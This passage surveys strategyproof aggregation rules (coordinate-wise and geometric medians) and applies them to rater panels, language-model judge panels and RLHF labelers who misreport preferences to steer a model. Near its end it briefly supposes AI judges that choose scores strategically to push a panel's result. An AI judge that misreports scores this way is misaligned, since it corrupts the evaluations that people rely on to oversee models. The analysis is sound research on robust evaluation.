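Kim and Roush had to assume continuity because some strategyproof rules are discontinuous. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, give an example on a line. The outcome is 1 if anybody reports a positive number and −1 otherwise. Raters with positive targets prefer 1 and can get it by reporting honestly, while nobody else can gain by lying. But if all the reports are 0 and one of them changes to 0.001, the outcome jumps from −1 to 1. Peters and colleagues proved in 1993 that a strategyproof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when the set of its possible outcomes is convex.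 A unanimous rule can produce every point in the plane, so if it is strategyproof, it is also continuous.

The efficiency result differs from the one on a line, where efficient rules can have n − 1 phantom votes. Taking the lowest report, for example, is efficient on a line. But if three raters report (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4), and the company takes the lowest score in each coordinate, the outcome is (0, 0), although all three would prefer (2, 2).

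The plain median avoids this problem in two dimensions. More than half of the raters report at least the outcome's helpfulness score, and more than half report at least its caution score. These two majorities share a member, so at least one report is at least as high as the outcome on both scores. The same argument gives a report in each of the other three quadrants around the outcome. No line can then separate the outcome from all the reports, so the outcome lies in their convex hull, which makes it efficient under Euclidean preferences. But with three coordinates, the three majorities need not share a member. Kim and Roush show that no such rule is efficient in three or more dimensions.

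### When raters weigh the scores differently

Border and Jordan, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1983, consider raters who may care more about some coordinates than others. In the simplest version, a rater with target t wants to minimize

a₁(z₁ − t₁)² + … + a_d(z_d − t_d)²,

where the weights a₁, …, a_d can be any positive numbers. These preferences are separable, meaning that what a rater prefers in one coordinate does not depend on the others. Border and Jordan prove that a rule is unanimous and strategyproof for all such raters exactly when it applies a separate unanimous and strategyproof rule to each coordinate. They extend the result to all separable preferences that are single-peaked in each coordinate.

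The theorem does not require anonymity, and the rule can differ from one coordinate to the next. For instance, a company could use the median for helpfulness and a weighted rule for caution. The Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies, adopted a weighted rule in 1954 to set Iran's annual oil output. Each member's vote counted in proportion to its fixed share, and the consortium chose the highest output such that members with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more.

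The theorem excludes rules that take medians along rotated axes, such as the medians of the sum and the difference of two scores. It also implies that the outcome depends only on the raters' targets. Even if a company asked raters how much they care about each score, a unanimous and strategyproof rule could not use the answers.

The proof relies on raters with very unequal weights. One step shows that the outcome's helpfulness score must lie between the lowest and highest helpfulness targets. Suppose the score were below all of them. Border and Jordan replace the raters one at a time with raters who share a target but hardly care about helpfulness. Strategyproofness prevents each replacement from moving the outcome's helpfulness score much closer to the shared target. After the last replacement, all the raters have the same target but the outcome still misses it, which contradicts unanimity.

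Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved a related theorem in 1993. According to Jennings and colleagues, the theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, such as a rating scale of whole numbers, and describes the rules by their winning coalitions. A winning coalition for a score is a group of raters large enough to bring the outcome up to at least that score. Under the ordinary median with five raters, any three raters form a winning coalition for every score.

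### Euclidean preferences in every dimension

These proofs compare raters who have the same target but different weights. With Euclidean preferences, two raters with the same target rank all outcomes identically, so the proofs do not apply. Euclidean preferences also do not favor any axes, because they depend only on the distance from the target and not on the direction. If strategyproof rules still work coordinate by coordinate, the reason must be in the rules rather than the preferences.

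Jia proves that they do in any number of dimensions, for deterministic rules with three or more raters. Besides strategyproofness and unanimity, the theorem assumes the three conditions in the table. For each condition, the last column gives a strategyproof and unanimous rule that violates only that condition.

| Condition | What it means | Rule that violates only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The rule ignores who submitted which report | A median that counts one of four raters twice |
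| Translation equivariance | If every report shifts by the same amount, so does the outcome | The median of five reports and two phantom votes at 0 |
| Bounded individual influence | With the other reports fixed, one rater can reach only a finite region | The lowest report |

The rule with phantom votes can violate translation equivariance. For the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the outcome is 2. If each rater subtracts 3, the outcome should be −1, but the two phantom votes make it 0.

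By Jia's theorem, a rule meets all five conditions exactly when it uses the same set of perpendicular axes whatever the reports and, on each axis, selects the reported value with a fixed rank from 2 to n − 1. For example, a rule for five raters could take the second-lowest helpfulness score and the fourth-lowest caution score. Bounded influence excludes the lowest and highest ranks. With three raters, only the middle rank remains, so the rule must be the coordinate-wise median along some set of perpendicular axes. For larger odd panels, the median is the only one of these rules that treats high and low scores symmetrically.

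Unanimity follows from the other conditions. If a strategyproof rule produces y for some set of reports, any rater can switch to reporting y without changing the outcome. If the raters switch one at a time, the outcome is still y when all of them report y. Translation equivariance makes every point a possible outcome, so this applies to every y.

Translation equivariance is the hardest condition to justify for a company with a fixed rating scale, because a score of 5 may have a meaning of its own. The earlier theorems show that dropping this condition in the plane only adds rules with phantom votes, at least for panels with an odd number of members. Jia leaves open what happens in higher dimensions without translation equivariance or bounded influence.

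### Why the menu has to be a box

Jia first shows that a unanimous strategyproof rule is continuous in any number of dimensions, extending the 1993 result for the plane. Therefore, every menu is convex and the outcome is the point of the menu nearest to the rater's report.

The case of three raters shows why the menu must then be a box. Suppose two of them report the points a and b. Under Jia's conditions, if two raters report the same point, that point is the outcome, so the third can get a by reporting a, or b by reporting b. The menu therefore contains both points and, since it is convex, the line segment between them. Jia shows that the menu fits inside the disk (a ball in higher dimensions) that has this segment as its diameter.

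The menu can be the rectangle with a and b at opposite corners, provided that its sides are always parallel to the same axes. The outcome is then the coordinate-wise median, whichever report we treat as the last. The menu cannot always be just the segment from a to b, or always the whole disk, because the outcome would then depend on which report we treat as the last, and the rule is anonymous. Suppose the three reports are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The point of each side nearest to the opposite corner is its midpoint, so the three segments give three different outcomes, and so do the three disks.

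Excluding every other shape is much harder. Jia shows that the menus behave like intervals on a line. For any three reports, the menus for the three pairs share exactly one point, the outcome. The geometry of nearest points then implies that the rule takes medians along a set of perpendicular axes.

For larger panels, the proof removes two raters at a time. Jia proves that when the reports of all but two raters are fixed, there is exactly one point that becomes the outcome if either of the two reports it, whatever the other reports. For example, suppose the rule is the median on a line and three of five raters report 2, 4 and 7. If a fourth reports 4, the median is 4 whatever the fifth reports, so the special point is 4, the median of the three fixed reports. Choosing the special point for each set of fixed reports defines a rule with two fewer raters. This rule is also strategyproof, and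 Jia proves that all its menus are boxes.

These boxes might still tilt differently depending on the other reports. To exclude this, Jia shows that if one menu extends infinitely far in some direction, so do all the others. If such a direction exists, one can choose it to be an axis of every box. The rule then splits into a rule on a line along that axis and a rule with one dimension fewer. If no such direction exists, all the menus are bounded, and one can remove two more raters. Repeating these steps leads to a rule on a line or a rule for at most three raters, which Jia classifies directly.

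The last step rebuilds the original rule from the smaller one. If the smaller rule selects the k-th lowest score along an axis, the rule with two more raters selects the (k + 1)-th lowest along that axis. In the example, the median of three scores is the second lowest, and the median of five is the third lowest.

### No strategyproof rule treats all directions alike

One can infer from Jia's theorem that the geometric median cannot be made strategyproof while keeping its symmetry. In two or more dimensions, a rule for three or more raters cannot be strategyproof if it is anonymous, unanimous and translation-equivariant, has bounded individual influence, and treats all directions alike, meaning that if all the reports rotate together, the outcome rotates with them.

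To see why, suppose the reports are at the corners of a regular polygon, with one corner for each rater. (In more than two dimensions, the polygon lies in a plane that contains two of the rule's axes.) Rotating the polygon by one corner gives the same set of reports, so the outcome must stay where it is. Within the plane, only the center stays in place. If the rule were strategyproof, then by Jia's theorem each coordinate of the outcome would equal the same coordinate of some report. But we can turn the polygon so that no corner shares a coordinate with the center. The outcome then cannot be the center, which is a contradiction.

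The geometric median meets all of these conditions, so no adjustment can make it strategyproof while preserving them. The skewed geometric median, which rescales the scores first, does not treat all directions alike, but it is not strategyproof either, because a stretched polygon gives the same contradiction with Jia's theorem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit Kim and Roush with discovering that the geometric median is not strategyproof in the plane. Goel and Hann-Caruthers derive this for panels with an odd number of members from the fact that the geometric median is anonymous and efficient but is not a coordinate-wise median.

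Giving up bounded influence would not remove the need to choose axes. Jia proves that a rater who can push the outcome infinitely far in one direction cannot also do so in the opposite direction, so a rule that treats all directions alike must allow neither. Giving up anonymity would remove the need, since dictatorship is strategyproof and favors no direction, but a company that wants an anonymous rule has to choose axes. It can use helpfulness and caution if those are what the scores measure, but there is no obvious choice when the coordinates have no individual meaning.

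### Coalitions that trade votes

No coalition can gain by misreporting under the median on a line, but two raters can sometimes gain under the coordinate-wise median when there are two or more coordinates. Among the five raters at the beginning of this section, the rater with the target (5, 1) is 3 points from the outcome (2, 2) on helpfulness but only 1 point from it on caution. The reverse is true for the rater with the target (1, 5). If they agree to both report (5, 5), the first raises the outcome on caution and the second raises it on helpfulness. The outcome is then (3, 3), which is closer to both of their targets.

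| Who misreports | Outcome | Distance from (5, 1) | Distance from (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 2) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Only the rater with target (5, 1) | (2, 3) | 3.61 | 2.24 |
| Only the rater with target (1, 5) | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Both | (3, 3) | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The agreement is hard to enforce because each rater does better by breaking it. If the other rater keeps the promise, a rater who reports honestly gets an outcome 2.24 from their target instead of 2.83. This prisoner's dilemma follows from strategyproofness, which makes honesty a best choice whatever the other rater does. Keeping reports secret therefore discourages such deals, but an organization that submits reports for several raters can carry them out without relying on trust.

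The same kind of trade works against every rule in Jia's theorem when there are two or more coordinates. Because the selected rank is never the lowest or the highest, some set of reports from the other raters lets each of the two raise the outcome on a score that matters more to the other. In a large panel, two raters can usually move each median only to a neighboring score, but two large factions could move it much further.

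### Raters who trade one score for another

Honesty can also fail for a single rater whose preferences are not separable. Suppose the other two raters report (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third has the target (2, 0.5) and wants to minimize

(a − 2)² + (b − 0.5)² + 0.8(a − 2)(b − 0.5),

where a is the outcome's helpfulness score and b its caution score. The last term is negative when one score is too low and the other too high. If the model is less helpful than this rater wants, some extra caution partly makes up for it.

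An honest report gives the outcome (1, 0.5), with a loss of 1. If the rater reports (2, 0.9) instead, the outcome is (1, 0.9), and the loss falls to 1 + 0.16 − 0.32 = 0.84. The menu is still a box, and an honest report still produces the point in it nearest to the target in straight-line distance. But this rater prefers another point in the box, because the best caution score now depends on the helpfulness score.

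If every rater made exactly this trade-off, the company could fix the problem by rotating the axes and taking the medians of the sum and the difference of the two scores. If u is the error in the sum and v is the error in the difference, each rater's loss is 0.7u² + 0.3v². This loss is separable, so honesty is a best choice.

This does not work if raters make different trade-offs, since each would need different axes. Border and Jordan show that if raters can have quadratic costs with even small cross terms like the one above, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are dictatorships. Moreno and Walker (1991), in *Nonmanipulable voting schemes when participants' interests are partially decomposable*, note similar results by Barberà and Peleg and by Zhou, who found that the classical impossibility theorem still holds when people may report only "reasonable" preferences. So if a company's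 raters make different trade-offs between helpfulness and caution, it cannot remove every incentive to lie by changing how it combines their scores, unless it lets one rater decide.

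## What the coordinate-wise median gives up

Suppose 101 raters score an answer for helpfulness and caution. Fifty report (1, 0), fifty report (0, 1) and one reports (0, 0). In each coordinate, 51 of the 101 scores are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). This matches one rater's report exactly and is a distance of 1 from each of the other hundred, for a total distance of 100. The geometric median is about (0.495, 0.495), with a total distance of about 71.4.

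On a line, the median of an odd number of reports never loses a majority vote. Here (0, 0) would lose to (0.5, 0.5) by 100 votes to 1. A majority wants a helpfulness score of 0 and a majority wants a caution score of 0, but only one voter belongs to both majorities, and combining the two scores gives an outcome that suits only that voter.

### The cost in total distance

A rule's approximation ratio compares its total distance to the raters' targets with the smallest possible total, in the worst case over all sets of targets. For the coordinate-wise median in the plane, a short argument shows that the ratio is at most √2, or about 1.41. It uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences in the two scores. City-block distance is never shorter than straight-line distance and never more than √2 times as long. Because an ordinary median minimizes the total difference in its own coordinate,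 the coordinate-wise median minimizes the total city-block distance. Therefore:

1. The median's straight-line total is at most its city-block total.
2. Its city-block total is at most the geometric median's city-block total.
3. That is at most √2 times the geometric median's straight-line total, which is the smallest possible.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers give the exact ratio for an odd number n of raters:

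√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

With an even number of raters, if the company always takes the lower of the two middle scores, the ratio is √2 for any panel size. For example, with two raters at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outcome is (0, 0) and the total distance is 2 instead of 1.41.

| Number of raters | Worst-case ratio in the plane |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 1.30 |
| 101 | 1.40 |
| Any even number | 1.41 |

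The worst case for three raters is a set of reports like (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance to the reports of 5, while the geometric median is (0, 1), with a total of 4.47. The example with 101 raters is almost the worst case for its size.

Many panels lose nothing. For example, both rules give (2, 2) for the five raters at the start of the previous section. The ratio also uses the raters' true targets, so a company that switched to the geometric median would reach the smallest total only if everyone still reported honestly, which that rule does not guarantee.

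With more than two scores per answer, the city-block argument shows that the ratio is at most √d for d coordinates. Meir published this bound in 2019. For five attributes, as in HelpSteer2, it is about 2.24. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, report that researchers generally believed the true ratio also grew like √d, but they prove that it never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions. Their examples come arbitrarily close to this limit as the number of dimensions grows, so no smaller constant works for every number of dimensions.

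### Why other truthful rules do no better

Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that in the plane, for an odd number of raters, no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a smaller ratio than the coordinate-wise median. Jia extended this result to any panel of at least three raters and any number of dimensions.

Jia first shows that if any rule had a smaller worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median, some rule that takes a score of fixed rank along each of a fixed set of axes would do at least as well as that rule. Suppose such a fixed-rank rule takes the second-lowest helpfulness score out of five. Its mirror image takes the second-highest and has the same worst-case ratio, because reflecting all the reports changes no distances. With several coordinates, each can be reflected separately, and the resulting outcomes are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median.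 Total distance to the reports is convex, so it is at most as large at the median as at the worst corner. The median's worst-case ratio is therefore no larger than the fixed-rank rule's.

The theorem requires anonymity, and with four raters, a rule that counts one rater's report twice can do better. Suppose the raters each give three scores and report (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). In each coordinate the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so taking the lower middle score gives (0, 0, 0), with a total distance of 7.73. The point (1, 1, 1) has a total distance of 5.20, so the ratio is about 1.49. If the company counts the first rater's report twice, the median of the five scores in each coordinate is 1, and the outcome is (1, 1, 1). Jia proves that counting one designated rater twice in a panel of four keeps the ratio at √2 in two or more dimensions, while every four-rater coordinate-wise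 median has a ratio of at least about 1.49 in three or more. This advantage disappears as the number of raters grows, because the best ratio that any deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve approaches the median's own limit.

A company with a good forecast of the best outcome can do better by adding copies of the forecast to the reports as phantom votes. The rule stays strategyproof as long as the forecast does not depend on the reports. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) gives the guarantees that Agrawal and colleagues proved for this method in the plane. With 100 raters and 50 copies, the total distance is at most 1.05 times the minimum if the forecast is exactly right, but it can be 3.16 times the minimum if the forecast is badly wrong. With 20 copies, the figures are 1.20 and 1.80.

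### Rotating the axes at random

Barak's main result is about a rule in which the company rotates all the reports by a random angle, takes the coordinate-wise median and rotates the result back. For any fixed angle, this is a coordinate-wise median along rotated axes. A rater with Euclidean preferences therefore gains nothing by lying, even if they know the angle, as long as the company draws it without looking at the reports.

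The ratio falls from √2 to 4/π, or about 1.27, when we average the total distance over all angles of the axes. The proof repeats the city-block argument in the rotated axes. The city-block length of an arrow of length 1 ranges from 1 along an axis to √2 along a diagonal. Its average over all directions is 4/π, which replaces √2 in the last step.

In the example with 101 raters, keeping the original axes gives the outcome (0, 0), and rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.5, 0.5). The total distance averages about 82 over all angles, compared with 100 for the original axes and 71.4 for the geometric median. Always rotating by 45 degrees would do even better here, but it would not lower the worst-case ratio, because the same example rotated by 45 degrees would be just as bad.

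Barak shows that 4/π is exact for this rule. Suppose there are two equally large groups at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and one rater very far above them. At almost every angle, this rater has the highest or lowest score on each axis, so the rule takes one coordinate from each group. The outcome is then a corner of a rectangle that has the two groups at opposite corners. The distances from the outcome to the two groups are two sides of this rectangle, and their sum averages 4/π times the diagonal over all angles. From any point on the segment between the groups, the sum would be just the diagonal. The groups have to be so large that the distant rater's own distance hardly affects the total.

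Picking one report at random is no better. If the reports are evenly spaced on a circle, the center is 1 radius from each of them, but any report is on average about 4/π radii from the others. So in the plane, no rule that always returns one of the reports can guarantee an average distance less than 4/π times the minimum. Nobody has shown whether some other randomized strategyproof rule can do better.

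The benefit of random rotation depends on the measure and the number of dimensions. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) considers measures that raise each distance to a power p, add the results and take the pth root. Larger values of p give more weight to large distances. With random rotation, the approximation ratio rises from 1.27 at p = 1 to 1.35 at p = 1.5 and √2 at p = 2, where fixed axes do equally well. In higher dimensions, Barak proves only that the ratio for total distance is at most 1.547 and that its lower bound approaches √2, and conjectures that the ratio never exceeds √2.

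Randomness also means that the same reports can produce different outcomes on different days, and Song notes that a guarantee about the average does not limit this variation. Rotation can also give raters who care more about one score than the other a reason to lie that they do not have with the original axes.

### Outcomes that do not fit together

Suppose three raters decide how to divide a training budget among coding, medicine and law. They report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each giving everything to a different subject. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the whole budget unspent. It lies outside the convex hull of the reports, and every rater would prefer an even split, which is at distance 0.82 from each report, while the median is at distance 1.

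The rule can also overspend. If the reports are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), the outcome is (½, ½, ½), or 150% of the budget. Dividing the result by its total gives an even split, but this correction brings back an incentive to lie. Suppose the first two reports stay the same and the third rater's target is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). An honest report gives medians of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which the correction turns into (0.38, 0.31, 0.31). If the third rater reports (0, ½, ½) instead, the corrected outcome is an even split, and its distance from the target falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

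A better remedy is to draw the axes inside the plane of valid splits. With three subjects this plane has two dimensions, and with an odd number of raters the median stays within the convex hull of the reports, so the budget always adds up. But the outcome depends on which axes the company chooses. Suppose three reports each give the whole budget to a different subject. They form an equilateral triangle in this plane. If one axis runs parallel to the side between coding and medicine, the median gives half the budget to coding, half to medicine and none to law. If an axis runs parallel to another side instead, a different subject gets nothing. The geometric median gives each subject a third.

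With four subjects, even this remedy can fail, because the set of valid splits is then three-dimensional. For one choice of axes, if three raters each give the whole budget to a different subject, the coordinate-wise median gives each of those subjects 50% and the fourth −50%.

The choice of axes matters for ordinary scores too, as the example with 101 raters showed. The rule is strategyproof for raters with Euclidean preferences whichever perpendicular axes are used, so strategyproofness is no reason to prefer one set over another. Someone who saw the reports before choosing the axes could pick the ones that gave the result they preferred, and raters who expected this would once again have a reason to lie.

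### Which median is more robust?

Both medians have a breakdown point that approaches one half in large panels. Allouah and colleagues use a finer measure, κ, which bounds the squared error relative to the variance of the honest reports. Their guarantees for the two medians on this measure are the same up to a constant factor.

In one dimension, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are the same, so the κ proved for the geometric median also holds for each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median. The squared error of the whole vector is the sum of the squared errors in its coordinates, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The same κ therefore holds for the whole vector in any number of dimensions.

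Karimireddy and colleagues use a different definition, and their guarantees favor the geometric median. They first sort the reports at random into small buckets and average each bucket, which reduces the variation among honest reports. Suppose a share δ of the reports is corrupt, and the expected squared distance between any two honest reports is at most ρ². Their upper limit on the expected squared error is then proportional to δρ² for the geometric median of the bucket averages, and to dδρ² for the coordinate-wise median. The extra factor d is only 5 with five attributes, but for a network with a million parameters it makes the limit practically useless.

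This is only an upper bound, so the coordinate-wise median may do better. Karimireddy and colleagues suspect that the factor comes from measuring disagreement among the honest inputs over the whole vector instead of coordinate by coordinate. Allouah and colleagues eliminate the dependence on dimension found in earlier analyses, and they cite this work as one of them.

There is still a real difference in how far the outcome can stray. The reports (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) are all 0.71 from the origin, but their coordinate-wise median is 0.87 from it, although nobody's report is corrupt. The geometric median cannot leave a ball that contains all the reports. More generally, suppose f of n reports are corrupt and the honest ones lie within a distance r of some point c. In each coordinate, at least n/2 − f honest reports are as far from c as the median is, and on the same side. Adding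 up the squares over all coordinates shows that the median is at most

r √(2(n − f) / (n − 2f))

from c, in any number of dimensions. With two corrupt reports out of ten this is 1.63r, compared with 1.03r for the geometric median.

Karimireddy and colleagues also compared the rules by training networks to recognize handwritten digits. In one test, 5 of 25 machines were Byzantine and simply copied an honest machine. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

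| Rule | Similar data on each machine | Different data on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93% | 93% |
| Geometric median | 93% | 79% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91% | 64% |

The geometric median did better than the coordinate-wise median, though its accuracy varied widely between runs when the machines had different data. In that case both medians did worse than the mean, because a median can give little weight to honest machines with unusual data. The copying attack makes this worse by adding weight to one machine's vector. It does little harm to the mean, but an attacker could ruin the mean with a single enormous vector.

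### Panels of AI judges

*RoPoLL* applies the geometric median to panels of language models that score answers, a setting where truthfulness may not be worth the drawbacks of the coordinate-wise median. Such panels usually average their scores, but a model can distort the average by giving nearly every answer top marks or by producing unreadable output, which the software records as zeros for every attribute. Across 13 models, unreadable output affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer2, but the smallest model failed on 33% of HelpSteer3 samples.

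The paper argues for the geometric median over the coordinate-wise median because the geometric median considers all the attributes together. In its illustration, the right scores are (2.5, 2.5) and a faulty judge reports (0, 5). Each score is within the allowed range, but the pair is 3.54 from the truth. The illustration is not convincing. If the other judges report about 2.5 for each attribute, 0 and 5 are the extreme values in their lists, and one such judge hardly moves the median of either list. The paper's better argument is that small errors in each coordinate add up to a distance that can grow like √d, but its error bound for the geometric median also grows like √d.

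The experiments used panels of three models. For each answer, the researchers replaced each model's scores with corrupt ones at a fixed rate between 0 and 50%, using four kinds of corruption. They then compared the combined scores with reference labels, mostly from human annotators on HelpSteer2 and from GPT-4 on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Corrupt scores | Geometric median against the mean | Geometric median against the coordinate-wise median |
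|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Within about 0.3 points | Close |
| Mirror image of the right scores | Within about 0.3 points | Close |
| Lowest or highest score at random for each attribute | Better at every rate from 10% | Better |
| Wild values far outside the scale | Error 10 to 1,000 times smaller | Close |

When the researchers replaced scores with random extremes at a rate of 30%, a panel of models with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error on HelpSteer2 of 1.18 points using the geometric median, about 19% less than the roughly 1.45 points using the mean. A single model with 675 billion parameters, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55 points. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and usually less than 1% larger. When the researchers replaced scores with the correct ones plus unbiased noise, the mean did slightly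 better, as theory predicts.

These tests go beyond what either median guarantees. If each of three judges fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail on about 22% of answers, and no median is reliable on those answers. At a 40% failure rate, at least two fail on about 35% of answers. This helps explain why, when each judge gave wild values 40% of the time, the geometric median's error on HelpSteer2 was still 9.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The mean's error was much larger, at about 4,951 points.

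*RoPoLL* assumes that judges are fallible but not strategic. In its model, a minority of the judges' scores are arbitrary and the rest are right on average. The researchers introduced the corrupted scores artificially, and they call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step. Real failures may also coincide. The judges' scores had average correlations of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, and if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, either median will reproduce it.

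None of the four kinds of corruption represents a judge that chooses its scores to move the panel's result toward a target. If the judges only malfunction, strategyproofness has no value, and the geometric median avoids the sacrifices needed to get it. If the judges are strategic, every report might be slightly false, so the assumption that most reports are right on average would no longer hold.

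## Training one model on feedback from labelers who want to steer it

Companies that train language models often ask labelers which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company first fits a reward model to the labelers' choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Labelers who care about how the finished model behaves can still choose strategically, even though they never submit a target.

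Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by d features, such as how helpful and how cautious it is. Labeler i has a reward vector θᵢ with one weight for each feature. An answer with features φ is worth θᵢ·φ to this labeler, the sum of each weight times the matching feature. A labeler with the vector (1, 0) cares only about helpfulness. A policy is a rule for choosing answers. The company wants the policy with the highest social welfare, which is the average value to all k labelers.

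The company sees only the labelers' choices. In the standard model, a labeler who values one answer Δ more than the other chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so the choice is nearly random when the two values are close. A strategic labeler chooses as someone with a different reward vector would. With enough comparisons, the company can infer the vector that the choices reflect, so we can suppose for now that each labeler reports a vector directly.

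### How one labeler redirects the model

Suppose the model can give answer a, with helpfulness ½ and caution ½, or answer b, with helpfulness ¾ and caution 0. Labeler 1 has the vector (1, 0) and labeler 2 has (0, 1). The company adds up the reported values and chooses the answer with the higher total.

| Labeler 1's report | Reported total for a | Reported total for b | Answer chosen | True value to labeler 1 | True value to labeler 2 |
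|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 0.75 | a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 | 0 |

Labeler 1 has no real objection to caution, but pretending to have one cancels labeler 2's preference. The same lie can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. If labeler 2's vector is (½, ½), the method chooses a when both labelers report honestly, and a is worth ½ to each. After the lie, a appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, while b appears to be worth at least ⅜ to both, so the method chooses b.

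Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeler can destroy almost all of the social welfare when the company maximizes the reported total. For example, suppose ten labelers have the vector (0.1, 0, 0) and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Answer a has the features (0.9999, 0, 0) and answer b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone reports honestly, the company chooses a, and the total value is about 1. If the eleventh labeler instead reports (0, 0, 1), claiming to value only the third feature, which no labeler values, b wins with a reported total of 0.99995 against 0.9999 for a. The true total value falls to 0.01, all of it received by the eleventh labeler.

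This lie works because the liar claims a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. The company could prevent it by rescaling all the reported vectors to the same length, but that would not prevent the first lie. The report (1, −1) becomes about (0.71, −0.71) when shortened to length 1, and b still wins, by 0.53 to 0.5.

### The worst-case cost of strategyproofness

A strategyproof method would remove these incentives, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average value to the labelers. With ten labelers, the loss can be 90%.

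The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Suppose there is one prompt with several answers, and each answer has its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule is a dictatorship if three or more answers can win.

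A dictatorship can do very badly. Suppose the dictator's favorite is everybody else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everybody else's favorite. The dictator's favorite then has a total value of about 1, while the second choice has almost k. A rule under which only one or two answers can ever win does no better, because all the labelers might agree on some other answer.

The theorem also covers randomized methods. Suppose each of the k labelers has a different favorite but all share the same second choice. Choosing a random labeler's favorite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k. The company could instead flip a coin between a random labeler's top two answers, which is also strategyproof and gets about half of the best total. But if each labeler has two private favorites ahead of the shared answer, this lottery's total also drops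 to about 1.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids this loss under additional assumptions. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, here the reward vector that makes a labeler's actual choices most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the MLE for each labeler from that labeler's n comparisons.
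2. Draw an ellipsoid around each estimate that is large enough to contain the vector behind the labeler's choices with high probability. Its size shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) (ignoring a logarithm), and it is longest in the directions that the comparisons tested least.
3. Pick one vector from each ellipsoid and take their coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians that result from all possible picks.
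4. For each policy, calculate its value under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Deploy the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

With unlimited data, each ellipsoid shrinks to a point, and the company deploys the best policy for the coordinate-wise median of the reward vectors. With less data, steps 4 and 5 make the method cautious. Suppose there is only one feature, and a policy can set it to any level z from −1 to 1. If the possible medians range from 0.1 to 0.5, every positive z is worth at least 0.1z, so the method chooses z = 1. If they range from −0.1 to 0.5, a positive z could lose value because it might be worth −0.1z, and so could a negative z, which might be worth 0.5z. The method then chooses z = 0, which is worth 0 whatever the median is.

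### Why the median needs a box

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for raters who want the outcome close to a target, but labelers here have no target and always want more of a feature they like. The median still works under Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, or box. The company can then set the model's average helpfulness to any level in its range without restricting the choice of caution.

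Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1. The best policy for a reward vector then sets each feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative, so only the signs of the median weights matter. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most labelers' weights are. Labelers therefore decide each feature by a separate majority vote. A labeler who wants more caution can do no better than report a positive weight on it, and a weight of 100 has the same effect as a weight of 0.1.

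Without a box, labelers no longer vote on each feature separately, and lying can help them. Take the answers a and b again, with the features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). A policy can mix them, but more helpfulness then means less caution. Suppose two labelers report (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5), and a third has the true vector (0.8, 0.2), which values a at 0.5 and b at 0.6. If the third labeler reports honestly, the median is (0.8, 0.5), under which a is worth 0.65 and b is worth 0.6, so the company chooses a. If the third labeler reports (2, 0.2) instead, the median becomes (2, 0.5), under which a is worth 1.25 and b is worth 1.5, so the company chooses b, the answer the third labeler prefers.

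The box assumption also lets the method avoid the impossibility theorem. In the theorem's proof, each answer has its own feature, so the model can give one answer more often only by giving others less often. With three answers, the possible averages form a triangle, not a box. Real features often conflict too. For instance, refusing a risky request makes a model more cautious but less helpful.

### How much a labeler can still gain

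Even with a box, honesty is only approximately the best choice, because the company has to estimate the vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain at most

C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

by misreporting, where C is a constant. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the features. It is large if, say, the labeler only saw pairs of equally cautious answers. Labelers cannot change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on which answers they compared and not on which they chose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler roughly halves the bound.

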